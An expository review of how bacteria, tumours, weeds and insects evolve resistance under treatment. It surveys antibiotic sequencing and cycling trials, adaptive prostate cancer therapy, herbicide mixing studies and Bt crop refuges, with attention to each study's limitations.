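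Maltas and Wood (2019), in *Pervasive and diverse collateral sensitivity profiles inform optimal strategies*, measured how evolving under one antibiotic changes resistance to others in *Enterococcus faecalis*, a gut bacterium that can infect the urinary tract and the heart. They let four populations evolve under each of 15 antibiotics for eight days, isolated one mutant from each population, and tested all 60 mutants against all 15 drugs. Resistance changed significantly in 73% of the 840 combinations that paired a mutant with a drug it had not evolved under. All but three mutants had become more vulnerable to at least one drug. Most changes were modest, and only 7% were larger than fourfold. Four populations that had evolved without any drug showed no such changes.

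How exposure to one antibiotic changed resistance to another was often hard to predict. Of the four mutants that evolved under daptomycin, which doctors sometimes use as a last resort, two became more resistant to ceftriaxone, one became more vulnerable, and one hardly changed. The effect could also change over time. In a follow-up experiment, Maltas and Wood exposed 32 more populations to linezolid and tested them against chloramphenicol. On day 5, a quarter were more vulnerable to chloramphenicol than their ancestor. By day 8, 17 of the 23 populations still in the analysis were highly resistant to it. Switching to chloramphenicol would have worked well in some populations on day 5 but failed in most on day 8.

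A drug sequence that keeps one drug effective can also make another drug, not yet in use, less effective. About 64% of the evolved populations became more resistant to daptomycin, although few of them had been exposed to it. However, drugs of the same class tended to produce similar patterns of resistance and vulnerability, which a controller could use.

### Planning with near and distant horizons

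Maltas and Wood turned their measurements for six of the drugs into a Markov decision process. The state is the population's level of resistance to each drug. With 11 possible levels per drug, there are about 1.8 million states. The action is the choice of the next drug. The model then picks one of the four patterns measured for that drug at random and adds its changes to the current levels, so the outcome of each step is random with known probabilities. The goal is to minimize the population's resistance to the drug in use, summed over all steps and discounted by γ.

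Researchers calculated the best policy for several discount factors (γ) between 0 and 0.99 and ran 1,000 simulations of each. With γ = 0, the controller always picked the drug that worked best at that moment, and resistance fell at first but eventually rose almost to its maximum. With γ = 0.99, average resistance to the drug in use stayed low indefinitely.

The far-sighted controller achieved this by usually giving a drug to which the bacteria had the lowest possible resistance and occasionally giving one to which they had the highest. The latter did little to stop growth, but it made the bacteria vulnerable to drugs that the controller could use next. When Maltas and Wood removed collateral sensitivity from the data, resistance quickly rose to its maximum even under the far-sighted policy.

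Simpler schedules cycle through drugs with collateral sensitivity to one another. In the long run, the best such cycles of three and four drugs did better than the controller with γ = 0 but worse than the one with γ = 0.99.

In the model, a step with a weak drug only adds to a running total, but for a patient with a severe infection it could mean days without effective treatment. Maltas and Wood suggest that adjusting γ might eventually help balance patients' immediate needs against a hospital's long-term interest in drugs that still work.

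### A 20-day test on living bacteria

For a laboratory test, Maltas and Wood chose four drugs and remeasured their collateral effects after two days of evolution instead of eight. They calculated policies for γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.78. In an experiment of ten two-day steps, these values give the last step 39% and 11% of the weight of the first.

Following such a policy exactly would have required measuring the bacteria's resistance to all four drugs before every step. Maltas and Wood instead took one drug sequence from a simulated run of each policy and followed it regardless of how the bacteria responded. Their simulations suggested that a fixed sequence would work almost as well as the exact policy for 20 days. The experiment therefore tested planning without feedback, whereas the simulated controllers of Kratz and colleagues responded to each new growth reading.

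Maltas and Wood divided 60 populations among 13 schedules: the two planned sequences, each of the four drugs alone, all six alternating pairs, and one repeating cycle of all four drugs. They measured the density of each population every 40 hours and added up the readings. Populations grew less in total under the planned sequences than under any other schedule, in some cases by a wide margin.

Growth also increased more slowly under the planned sequences than under nearly all the others. The difference was barely significant against single drugs and alternating pairs (one-sided p = 0.04 and 0.05) and clearer against the four-drug cycle (p = 0.01). Growth did not increase under one alternating pair, but those bacteria had already reached about 60% of normal growth by the second day and probably had little further to adapt.

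The four-drug cycle is the weakest part of the comparison. Maltas and Wood tested only one of the 24 possible orders of the four drugs. Their simulations suggested that some of the others would do better, and they acknowledge that one might have equalled the planned sequences. The experiment shows that planning can beat simple schedules, but not that it beats the best of them. Ten steps are also too few to test the prediction that a far-sighted policy keeps resistance low indefinitely.

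The model assumes that the probabilities of a drug's collateral effects don't depend on the bacteria's history. This is doubtful, because the response to chloramphenicol reversed within days in the populations under linezolid. The planned drug sequences still worked, which suggests that a plan can work despite some errors in its model, at least for 20 days in a single species with no immune system present.

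### Rotating antibiotics in intensive care

New patients bring new bacteria onto a hospital ward, and these can spread between patients. Since the 1980s, doctors have tried to slow resistance on wards by rotating antibiotics, a strategy that CIDRAP's *Antibiotic cycling, mixing don't affect resistance, study says* (2018) compares to crop rotation. In antibiotic cycling, doctors prefer one drug for every patient for several weeks, then change to another. In mixing, they change drugs with each new course of treatment. Either way, bacteria that have adapted to one drug should soon encounter a different one.

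Eight intensive care units in five European countries tried cycling and mixing for nine months each, in random order, as van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues report in *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on antibiotic resistance* (2018). The units rotated three classes of antibiotics, changing every six weeks during cycling. Once a month, researchers swabbed all the patients present. They found the resistant bacteria they were tracking in 168 of 745 patients (23%) during cycling and 184 of 853 (22%) during mixing. The uncertainty range for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points in favour of cycling to 5 in favour of mixing. Death rates were also similar, at 11% during cycling and 12% during mixing.

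Poor compliance does not fully explain this result, because doctors cut their use of carbapenems by half, and of each of the other two classes by about 60%, when another class was preferred. But the three classes made up only about 42% of all antibiotics used on the wards, and total antibiotic use did not change. Van Duijn and colleagues also point to theoretical work that predicted little effect from either strategy in real hospitals, and they expect a larger effect from reducing total antibiotic use.

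Some patients also brought resistant bacteria with them, which a drug schedule on the ward cannot prevent. Among patients tested within two days of admission, 12% carried resistant bacteria during cycling and 8% during mixing.

Another possible reason is that the three classes are all β-lactams, which are chemically related, and some bacteria have defences that work against more than one of them. The trial used these classes because doctors considered them equally acceptable for treating the infections, not because resistance to one was known to cause vulnerability to another. It therefore tested whether the pattern in which drugs are varied makes a difference by itself, not the kind of steering that Maltas and Wood studied. Van Duijn told CIDRAP that many rotation strategies are possible and that the trial had tested just two.

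The trial also did not compare rotation with no rotation. In the four months before it began, 28% of patients carried the resistant bacteria, more than under either strategy. But those months always came first, so other changes over time could explain the decline.

In *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing*, Van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues (2022) later analysed which patients picked up resistant bacteria during 1,613 admissions to seven of the units. Patients acquired resistant bacteria in 7.3% of admissions during cycling and 5.1% during mixing, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.13). After adjustment for age, length of stay and other factors, the odds were 38% lower during mixing, with an uncertainty range from 62% lower to no difference. Doctors also tested patients less often during mixing, so they may have missed some cases. The data do not rule out a modest advantage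 for mixing.

Cycling had looked more effective in studies without random assignment. *The Effect of Antibiotic‐Cycling Strategy on Antibiotic‐Resistant Bacterial Infections* (2020) pooled earlier studies and found 27% less resistance during cycling in those where cycling came after the comparison period. In the one study where cycling came first, the later period of mixing did better. The two randomized studies, when combined, showed no difference between the strategies. Hospitals often improve infection control during a study, so whichever strategy comes second tends to look better.

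Accidents can also distort results from a single ward. In *Evaluation of a Mixing versus a Cycling Strategy of Antibiotic Use* (2016), the rate at which patients in one intensive care unit acquired resistant bacteria was 4.9 percentage points higher during mixing than during cycling. Part of the difference came from an outbreak caused by a contaminated skin-care product.

### Choosing antibiotics from patient records

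Rotation schedules treat all patients alike, although patients carry different bacteria. In *Minimizing treatment-induced emergence of antibiotic resistance in bacterial infections*, Stracy, Snitser and colleagues (2022) used records from Maccabi, an Israeli health service, to look for antibiotics that were less likely to leave each patient with a resistant infection. They analysed 140,349 treated urinary tract infections and 7,365 treated wound infections.

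Even when laboratory tests had shown that the drug should work, 9.2% of urinary infections returned within four weeks of treatment. More than 30% of the infections that returned after treatment had gained resistance to the drug. Compared with no treatment, a suitable antibiotic lowered the overall risk that an infection would return but raised the risk that it would return in resistant form.

Stracy and colleagues sequenced bacteria from 510 patients whose urinary infections had returned, to find out where the resistance came from. In *E. coli* infections that had gained resistance, a different strain was responsible 93% of the time. In the other cases, the original strain had become resistant by acquiring a resistance gene rather than through a new mutation in its own genes. Many of the resistant infections involved a different species.

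The resistant bacteria were probably already living elsewhere in the patient's body, such as the gut. Treatment mostly selected variants that were already present, as with the black-grass that was resistant before farmers had the herbicide. A controller that monitors only the bacteria causing the current infection would not detect these variants. Medical records can provide evidence of them, because patients who had an earlier infection resistant to a drug were more likely to develop resistance to it again, even up to four years later.

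Stracy and colleagues trained a model for each antibiotic to predict this risk from a patient's age, sex, earlier infections and a few other facts. They applied the models to infections from a later period. For 77% of urinary infections, another suitable antibiotic had a lower predicted risk than the one the doctor prescribed. Always choosing the drug with the lowest predicted risk would have reduced the total risk by 70% for urinary infections and 74% for wound infections. When they required each antibiotic to be used as often as doctors had used it, the predicted reduction was 48% for both types of infection.

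These figures are estimates of what would have happened with other drugs, because the records show each patient's outcome only with the drug they received. Doctors may have chosen drugs for reasons missing from the records, such as how ill the patient looked, and those reasons may also have affected the outcome. Picking the lowest of several uncertain predictions also makes the predicted benefit too large, an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

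There is some evidence that the predictions are useful. Stracy and colleagues marked the 15% of treatments with the highest predicted risk as unrecommended. For every antibiotic, recipients for whom it was unrecommended developed resistance significantly more often than recipients for whom it was recommended. A much simpler rule, choosing at random among the drugs to which the patient has not had a resistant infection, also reduced the estimated risk, but by less.

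Widespread use could also change the bacteria the models learned from. If doctors switched many patients to the antibiotics with the lowest predicted risk, selection for resistance to those antibiotics would increase. The version that leaves the total use of each drug unchanged largely avoids this problem, since it only changes which patient gets which drug. Its 48% is therefore the more cautious figure for planning.

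A randomised trial has shown that doctors will act on related estimates of a patient's personal risk. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 59 American hospitals to two groups. In one group, a message recommended a narrower drug when a doctor ordered a broad-spectrum antibiotic, which kills many kinds of bacteria, for a patient with less than a 10% estimated risk of a highly resistant urinary infection. The doctor could override the recommendation. Use of broad-spectrum antibiotics in the first three days fell by 17.4% compared with the other hospitals, without longer stays or earlier transfers to intensive care.

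The trial's algorithm estimated whether the current infection was already resistant, whereas that of Stracy and colleagues predicted whether treatment would lead to a resistant infection later. The hospitals with the messages also received extra training and feedback, so the messages may not have caused the whole effect. Less use of broad-spectrum drugs should reduce selection for resistance, but Gohil and colleagues measured what doctors prescribed and did not test whether selection fell.

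### Adaptive therapy for prostate cancer

A tumour is a more closed population than the bacteria on a ward, because other patients do not bring in resistant cells. Clinicians can also often track its size with a blood test. Adaptive therapy uses such measurements to time pauses in treatment, so that enough sensitive cells survive to compete with resistant ones.

The first trial began in 2015 at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017) reported early results in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*. The patients had prostate cancer that had spread and was growing despite treatment to lower testosterone. Doctors estimated tumour size from the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that prostate cells make. They paused the drug abiraterone when PSA fell to half its original level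 and restarted it when PSA returned to the original level.

A later version of the trial's mathematical model has two cell types, S sensitive cells and R resistant ones. The growth rate of the resistant cells is proportional to

1 − (R + αS)/K

where K is the tumour's carrying capacity and α is how strongly one sensitive cell holds back the resistant ones, compared with the effect of another resistant cell. Suppose, for illustration, that K = 10,000, α = 1.5 and resistant cells are still rare.

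| Sensitive cells | Growth of resistant cells, as a share of their maximum rate |
|---|---|
| 8,000 (before treatment) | −20% (they decline) |
| 4,000 (when adaptive therapy pauses) | 40% |
| 1,000 (after long continuous treatment) | 85% |

Continuous treatment kills most of the sensitive cells that compete with the resistant ones, which then multiply at close to their full speed. If treatment pauses early, the sensitive cells recover and can reduce the number of resistant ones. With α = 1, however, a tumour of 8,000 sensitive cells would only slow the resistant ones to 20% of their maximum rate, so the pauses would delay resistance but could not reverse it.

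The 2017 results covered 11 patients. According to *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic* (2025), they received 47% of the standard amount of the drug. The median time before their cancer progressed was at least 27 months, compared with 16.5 months under standard treatment.

Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, objected that the trial's figure for standard treatment came from earlier patients who were not properly comparable, and that the trial's report lacked details about its own patients and ignored known confounding factors. Mistry concluded that there was still no evidence that adaptive dosing was better, and that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a randomised trial had tested adaptive dosing.

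The trial enrolled only men whose PSA had already fallen by at least half on abiraterone, as Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues explained in *Response to Mistry* (2021). These men would probably do better than average on any dosing schedule, so a fair comparison needs men who had responded equally well.

*Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) reported longer follow-up and a better comparison, between 17 men on adaptive therapy and 16 men treated continuously at the same centre during the same years. All 33 had met the entry requirements, including the initial fall in PSA.

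| | Adaptive | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time to progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Still alive at the time of the report | 7 | 0 |

The men on adaptive therapy spent 46% of their time in the trial off the drug. Four were still cycling between treatment and pauses after more than four years. Even if the pauses did not delay resistance, spending almost half the time off the drug without an obvious loss of control over the cancer would be valuable.

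The survival difference is large, but the men were not randomly assigned to their groups. The researchers found the comparison group by searching medical records for men who had chosen standard treatment. Men who join a trial may differ from those who do not, for example in general health or how closely they follow medical advice. The two groups were similar in average age and where the cancer had spread, but with so few patients, other chance differences could greatly affect the result.

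The trial's rules may also have lengthened the recorded time to progression. If a scan showed growth while a man was off the drug, he restarted it and could return to the cycle once the tumour had shrunk. Only progression during treatment ended his participation. Men on continuous treatment had no pauses, so any growth on a scan counted as progression. Survival is the more convincing result because this difference would not affect it.

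The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also indirect. Zhang and colleagues inferred the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells, rather than counting them, by fitting the model to PSA levels and assuming that both types make roughly equal amounts of PSA. In the fitted model, sensitive cells suppressed resistant ones two to three times as strongly as the team had estimated before the trial, and the pauses reduced the number of resistant cells in the four men who were still cycling. Simulations also suggested that several other men would have done better if doctors had stopped the drug sooner after PSA had halved.

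Earlier randomised trials of pauses in hormone treatment for prostate cancer found little or no difference from continuous treatment, according to *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* (2025). In those trials, all patients followed the same schedule regardless of how their tumours responded. Zhang and colleagues argue that one of the trials could not have worked because it began with eight months of continuous treatment, which in their simulations left almost no sensitive cells to compete with the resistant ones. Their explanation is plausible, but they offered it after the trial's results were known.

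*A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* (2022) extends the approach to an earlier stage of the disease, when the cancer still responds to lower testosterone. For the later stage, ANZadapt randomly assigns patients to adaptive or continuous treatment, the kind of design Mistry asked for. This prevents patients from choosing their own group, and a larger trial can also show whether the benefit is anywhere near as large as it seemed in 17 men.

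### The dispute over high and moderate doses

Adaptive therapy contradicts a long-standing rule in medicine, which is to treat a disease as aggressively as the patient can bear. *A survey of open questions in adaptive therapy* (West, Kim, Noble and colleagues, 2023) says in its introduction that a "more is better" approach still prevails in cancer treatment. Many doctors have applied the same reasoning to infections.

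The argument for high doses is that they can prevent resistance from appearing. Suppose an infection contains a million bacteria, none of them resistant, and one cell division in a billion produces a resistant mutant. If a high dose clears the infection within about five million further divisions, the chance that a resistant mutant appears is about 0.5%. If a gentler treatment holds the population at a million for 1,000 generations, about a billion divisions occur, and the chance rises to 63%. A high dose may also kill partly resistant bacteria that would survive a lower one.

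The biologists Andrew Read and Troy Day challenged the general rule. A high dose reduces the number of new mutants, but it also removes the competitors of any resistant cells that are already present and survive it. Suppose the same mutation rate applies to a tumour of a billion cells. Its cells have divided at least a billion times and have probably already produced a resistant cell. Killing the rest quickly would then be too late to prevent resistance and would give the resistant cells more room to grow.

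In Read and Day's analysis, the risk of resistance is often greatest at intermediate doses, because these doses allow many new mutants to arise and also favour them strongly. The best choice may therefore be either the highest safe dose or the lowest effective one, rather than one in between.

Peter Ankomah and Bruce Levin defended the usual practice for ordinary infections, a full course at a high dose. They added the immune system to their models and found that, under most conditions, this treatment cleared the infection faster and made resistance less likely. The immune system can kill a small number of surviving bacteria, including resistant ones, so removing the resistant bacteria's competitors does less harm. Patients with weak immune systems would have less of this protection.

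Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the particular disease: whether resistant cells are present at the start, whether any safe dose kills them, and whether sensitive cells hold them back. In the patients studied by Stracy and colleagues, resistant strains usually seem to have been present already, which weakens the argument from new mutations. But the study did not compare doses, so it cannot show that lower ones would have been better.

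The third of these facts is the hardest to establish for tumours. Zhang and colleagues argue that resistance usually reduces fitness, because sensitive cells make up most of the tumour before treatment and so must be fitter without the drug. But resistant cells might be rare simply because they arose recently.

Leaving more cancer cells alive is risky because they continue to divide and can acquire new mutations, and a larger tumour may cause symptoms or spread. The 2022 report on the early-stage prostate trial limits its argument for adaptive therapy to cases where a cure is not achievable. In Dimitrov and Spigler's simulated tumour, a similar low-dose policy missed a possible cure. Part of the dispute is about the goal of treatment, since the Stackelberg models of incurable tumours favoured a lower dose only because their objective also counted toxicity and resistance.

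## Farm records of evolved resistance

The hospital trials of antibiotic rotation lasted less than two years, and the prostate cancer trial treated 17 men. Farmers have fought weeds and insects for much longer and across whole countries, and scientists have reported herbicide resistance since the 1950s. The controllers in this record are people, most of whom chose each year's treatment to protect that year's harvest, much as a controller with a low discount factor would.

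### Counting resistant weeds

Heap's *International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database* (2026) listed 548 cases of resistance on 10 June 2026. Each case pairs one weed species with one site of action, the part of a plant's biochemistry that a herbicide disrupts. The cases involve 275 species in 76 countries, and weeds have evolved resistance at 21 of the 31 known sites. *Global perspective of herbicide-resistant weeds* (2014) counted 404 cases in 220 species, so the total has grown by about 12 cases a year.

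The database counts each pairing once, whether the resistant weeds occupy one field or a million hectares, so the total does not measure damage. It also keeps cases that no longer matter much. According to the 2014 paper, 71 species are resistant to triazines, an older group of herbicides, but these weeds became less important as farmers switched to other products.

In the United States, many farmers switched to glyphosate. It kills most plants, so it was of little use on a growing crop until 1996, when seed companies released soybeans that tolerate it. From 2003 onwards, American farmers planted such varieties on more than 80% of their soybean land every year, according to *Confirmation of herbicide resistance mutations*. Weeds across millions of hectares were then exposed to the same herbicide season after season.

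Scientists described the first glyphosate-resistant weed, a ryegrass, in 1996, the same year glyphosate-resistant crops were introduced, so resistance did not begin with those crops. *The Triple Amino Acid Substitution* counts 43 resistant weed species since then. *Argentinean Farmers' Attitudes Toward Collective Management of Herbicide Resistance*, in Agricultural Policy Review, reports that the United States documented its first in 2000 and Argentina in 2005, and that each had 18 by 2023. In 2004, scientists in Georgia confirmed resistance in Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing weed. Five times the usual dose achieved only 46% control of those plants. They carried a hundred or more copies of the gene for the protein that glyphosate blocks, which suggests that a somewhat higher dose would not have solved the problem for long.

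### Mixing and rotating herbicides in Illinois

Advisers had long told farmers to vary their herbicides, but few studies had compared ways of doing so across many farms. Evans, Tranel and colleagues made such a comparison for waterhemp, a tall weed of corn and soybean fields, in *Managing the evolution of herbicide resistance* (online 2015, print 2016). Hager, a co-author, summarized the work in *Slowing the Evolution of Weed Resistance to Herbicides* (2015).

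The team collected more than 500 site-years of spraying records (a site-year is one field in one year) from 105 Illinois grain fields. About half the fields had glyphosate-resistant waterhemp. The researchers compared the fields with and without it on 66 variables, covering soil, landscape, the weeds and how farmers managed them.

Farmers' management practices predicted resistance best. Resistant waterhemp was most common where farmers had used glyphosate in more than 75% of seasons, where they had used few modes of action each year, and where they had changed herbicides annually. A mode of action is the way a herbicide kills, so two products that kill the same way count as one. Fields that received an average of 2.5 modes of action per application were 83 times less likely to develop resistance within four to six years than fields that received 1.5. Because the data cover only about a hundred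 fields, the figure of 83 is much less certain than the finding that fields with more modes of action per application were less likely to develop resistance.

The order of events supports the team's reading. The mixing data came from 2004 to 2006 and the resistance tests from 2010, according to *Keith Richards, not Jimi Hendrix*, an article by AHRI, an Australian group that studies herbicide resistance. Farmers therefore did not start mixing because of the test results. But some may have changed herbicides because they had already noticed weeds surviving, which could explain part of the link between rotation and resistance.

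Even so, rotation alone probably helps little. Tranel told AHRI that "rotating herbicides buys you time, mixing buys you shots". If a herbicide fails after five uses, a farmer who sprays it every second year gets ten years out of it, but still only five uses. Rotation would add uses only if resistance declined in the years between, and in waterhemp it hardly does. Illinois Extension reports that Tranel's group kept waterhemp for six generations without herbicide, and almost all the types of resistance stayed as common as before. The one that declined fell by less than 10% a year, so halving it would have taken about nine years.

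Potato Grower's *Is More Really More* (2016) describes a controlled field experiment by Hugh Beckie and Xavier Reboud that supports the same conclusion. When they used a herbicide by itself once in four years, resistant weeds produced nearly eight times as much seed. When they applied the same herbicide every year together with a second effective one, resistance remained about as common as where they had never used the first. The article calls this a paradox of resistance management, because slowing resistance to a herbicide may require spraying more herbicide in total.

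### Black-grass in England

A larger study of black-grass found no such benefit. Hicks, Comont and colleagues surveyed 138 wheat fields on 71 English farms (*The factors driving evolved herbicide resistance at a national scale*, 2018). They chose two fields on each farm, one with many black-grass plants and one with fewer, and obtained up to ten years of management records for 96 of the fields. They also grew plants from collected seed in a glasshouse and sprayed them with three common herbicides.

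In 79% of the populations, each of the three herbicides killed fewer than 80% of the plants. Resistance was higher where farmers had sprayed on more days per year. The number of modes of action they had used was a weaker predictor and was dropped from the analysis once spraying days were included. Ploughing, crop choice and cultivation intensity had no detectable effect on resistance.

However, the two measures of herbicide use were hard to separate, because farmers who sprayed more often also used more modes of action (rank correlation 0.87 for 2004 to 2009 and 0.83 for 2010 to 2014). Few farms can have combined many modes of action with few spraying days, and a benefit of diversity would show up on those farms. The study gives good evidence that diversity did not protect farmers who sprayed often from resistance, but weaker evidence that diversity has no effect.

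Resistance could also have caused the frequent spraying. Hicks and colleagues argue against this for three reasons: spraying in the earlier period also predicted resistance, the pattern held for the newest of the three herbicides too, and farmers with denser weeds had not used more herbicide. The first reason is not decisive, because black-grass was already resistant on many farms before 2004. The third is stronger, because resistance would lead farmers to spray more mainly by leaving more weeds alive.

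In ten fields with detailed yield maps, farmers had spent £105 to £176 per hectare on black-grass herbicides, and those with few weeds had spent about as much as those with many. Yet only dense patches of black-grass noticeably reduced the yield. As controllers, these farmers hardly adjusted their actions to the state of the population, so they put strong selection on weeds that were doing little harm. Hicks and colleagues suggest that farmers weigh the damage weeds do against the resistance that spraying selects for.

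### Why mixing helped in one study and not the other

The Illinois team counted modes of action in each application, while the English team counted them over a whole year, so the English count did not distinguish two herbicides mixed in one tank from two applied a month apart. The studies also began at different stages of resistance. Glyphosate resistance was new in Illinois, whereas most English black-grass already resisted several products, and a herbicide that no longer works does not protect the others in a mixture.

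The weeds also had different defences. The Illinois waterhemp had a specialist defence that works only against glyphosate. Plants can also evolve generalist defences, such as enzymes that break down several unrelated herbicides. The table shows how the type of defence changes the effect of mixing herbicides. It gives the approximate number of years until resistant weeds are as common as susceptible ones, assuming that each of two herbicides kills 95% of the susceptible weeds it reaches, 10% of weeds escape each year's spraying by emerging late, and one weed in a million is resistant at the start.

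| Defence | First herbicide every year | The two in alternate years | Both together every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist (first herbicide only) | 7 | 14 | 40 |
| Generalist (both herbicides) | 7 | 7 | 6 |

When the first herbicide is used alone, 10% of susceptible weeds escape it and a twentieth of the rest survive it, so 14.5% remain alive. All the resistant weeds survive, so the odds of resistance grow by a factor of 1/0.145, or 6.9, each year. The mixture leaves alive 10.2% of susceptible weeds and 14.5% of weeds with the specialist defence, so the odds of the specialist defence grow by a factor of only 1.4. Weeds with the generalist defence all survive the mixture, so the odds of that defence grow by a factor of 9.8. Compared with the first herbicide alone, the mixture therefore greatly slows the spread of the specialist defence but slightly speeds up the spread of the generalist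 one.

The 40-year figure is an upper limit, because crossing would eventually combine specialist defences against both herbicides in one plant. It also depends on some weeds escaping the spray. If the spray reached every weed, the second herbicide would kill the same proportion of susceptible and specialist weeds, and the odds of resistance to the first herbicide would grow 20-fold a year with or without the second. The mixture would then help only by leaving fewer weeds in total.

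In *Evolution of generalist resistance to herbicide mixtures reveals a trade-off*, Comont, Lowe and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in 132 of the English black-grass populations. They tested for specialist resistance by examining the genes that the herbicides target, and for generalist resistance by measuring a protein that tends to be abundant in plants that have it. Where farmers had used more mixtures, specialist resistance was rarer and the protein was more abundant.

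The net effect depended on the herbicide. For one of the three, specialist resistance explained nearly all the survival, and populations with a history of mixtures were less resistant to it. For the other two, more plants survived than specialist resistance could explain, and mixtures made no overall difference. Comont and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not prove mixtures caused the pattern. They cite an experiment in which algae exposed to a herbicide mixture evolved broader resistance than algae exposed to its components separately.

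The Illinois result has strongly influenced farm advice. In the University of Illinois' *Tank-mixing herbicides may not be enough to avoid herbicide resistance*, Hager warned that farmers relied too heavily on mixtures. Waterhemp has evolved resistance to at least seven modes of action, and some populations resist herbicides they have never encountered. Hager advises using whatever means are available to stop every surviving weed from setting seed, because then no kind of resistance can spread.

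### How a refuge slows resistance

With some insecticidal crops, farmers deliberately leave part of a pest population untreated, unlike the weeds that escaped spraying by accident in the mixture example. Since 1996, farmers have planted crops with genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, which make the plants produce proteins that kill certain insects. Insects that feed on these crops are exposed to the proteins all season. Tabashnik (2025), in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops*, recalls that modellers in 1997 predicted resistance in as little as three years.

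A refuge, in this case, is an area of plants without the toxin. It works best when resistance is recessive, which means that an insect survives on the Bt crop only if it inherits a resistant copy of a gene from both parents. Let p be the share of all copies of the gene that are resistant. If insects mate at random, then

insects with two resistant copies = p²

insects with one resistant copy = 2p(1 − p)

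If the resistance allele has a frequency of p = 0.001, about one insect in 500 has one copy and one in a million has two. The Bt crop still kills the insects with one copy, which carry 99.9% of the resistant copies.

Suppose a million larvae hatch and 10% of the land is refuge. About 900,000 larvae feed on the Bt crop, and on average one survives. The 100,000 in the refuge also survive, and nearly all of them are susceptible. The resistant insect will almost certainly mate with a susceptible one from the refuge, and their offspring, each with one copy of the resistance gene, will die if they feed on the Bt crop. Without a refuge, only resistant insects would be left to mate.

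The next table shows how many generations pass before at least half of the insects are resistant. It assumes that p starts at 0.001, that the Bt crop kills every susceptible insect, and that resistance does not reduce fitness.

| Inheritance of resistance | No refuge | 5% refuge | 10% refuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recessive (two copies needed) | 1 | about 60 | about 120 |
| Dominant (one copy is enough) | 1 | 3 | 3 |

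When resistance is recessive, it spreads slowly at first. With a 10% refuge, p takes about 115 generations to rise from 0.1% to 10%, and then half the insects are resistant after only about four more. When resistance is dominant, the crop no longer kills the offspring of a resistant and a susceptible insect, so a small refuge delays resistance by almost nothing. A crop with a higher dose of toxin can help, because it may kill insects with one copy of the resistance gene that would survive a lower dose. Larger refuges can also help, and *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* reports a benefit even when resistance is dominant.

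### Where refuges worked and where they failed

*Global patterns of insect resistance to transgenic Bt crops* (Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière, 2023) reviewed monitoring data from the first 25 years of Bt crops. It covered 73 cases, each the response of one pest species in one country to one toxin. Practical resistance, which means that more than half the insects in a population are resistant and the crop controls them less well in the field, occurred in 26 cases, up from 3 in 2005. Another 17 cases showed inherited declines in susceptibility but no reported loss of control, and 30 showed no decline.

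By August 2024, Tabashnik had updated the count to 30 cases of practical resistance out of 80. *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* (2025) gives a count of at least 31.

The pink bollworm, a moth whose larvae feed inside cotton bolls, has evolved resistance to Bt cotton to different degrees in the three countries that grow the most cotton. In India, farmers planted few refuges, and within ten years the insect was resistant to cotton with two Bt toxins. In China, resistance rose while refuges were scarce and fell when they became more common. In the United States, the pest did not evolve practical resistance in more than 28 years. American farmers planted refuges for the first ten years, and then an eradication programme replaced them.

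Planes and crews in Arizona released 11.4 billion sterile moths from 2006 to 2014. The moths replaced the refuge, because a rare resistant survivor would most likely mate with one of them and leave no offspring. Researchers found no larvae in the 86,413 bolls of non-Bt cotton they examined between 2010 and 2018, and the government declared the pest eradicated from the country's cotton in 2018.

The timing of the switch to new cotton varieties affected resistance in a group of related moths that attack cotton in Australia and the United States. Australian growers kept 70% of their cotton free of Bt until 2003. They then replaced one-toxin cotton with a two-toxin version, without growing the two side by side, and the moths there remained susceptible to both toxins. American rules required a refuge of at least 4% Bt-free cotton. The American species was resistant to the first toxin by 2002.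 Farmers then grew one-toxin and two-toxin cotton together for eight years, and the species is now resistant to both toxins.

Combining toxins, like mixing herbicides, works because each one kills pests that resist the other. Once insects resist one toxin, only the other still kills them, and the crop selects for resistance to that one too. The western corn rootworm followed this sequence in the Corn Belt. Companies introduced Bt corn against rootworms in 2003, and researchers have reported resistance since 2009, according to Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025). *Sequential evolution of resistance by western corn rootworm to multiple Bacillus thuringiensis* describes how the insects became resistant to one toxin, then to another, and badly damaged corn that contained both.

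Companies then added a third trait, which works by interfering with the insect's genes. The 2025 rootworm paper analysed 998 measurements from 12 field studies and found that this newer corn also suffered more root damage where insects already resisted the Bt toxins. The toxins killed fewer insects there, so most of the killing depended on the new trait, which was better at reducing the number of adult beetles than at preventing root damage. Resistance to the Bt toxins did not appear to protect the insects from the new trait.

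### Missing comparisons and unrecorded cases

No one can observe what would have happened to India's pink bollworms if refuges had been plentiful. The three countries differ in climate, farm size and regulation as well as in refuges, and the Australian and American moths are different species. Tabashnik argues that resistance has generally evolved more slowly where it was recessive and refuges were abundant, as theory predicts. That agreement across many cases is better evidence than a comparison of any two countries, but governments did not assign refuges at random.

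Randomized trials would be difficult because insects, pollen and seed move between farms. Resistant moths from an experimental field without a refuge could fly into neighbouring fields and spoil the comparison. Researchers would need to assign whole regions to different strategies for many years. Movement may matter less for some weeds, since the Illinois team found that being close to resistant fields was not an important predictor of resistance in waterhemp.

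The records also leave out many successes. A weed that has remained susceptible through thirty years of spraying gets no entry in Heap's database, and scientists have little reason to publish a test that finds nothing new. We therefore don't know how many populations faced a given practice without evolving resistance, so we can't calculate how often that practice prevents it. The Bt reviews do include cases with no decline in susceptibility, but only where somebody monitored the pest.

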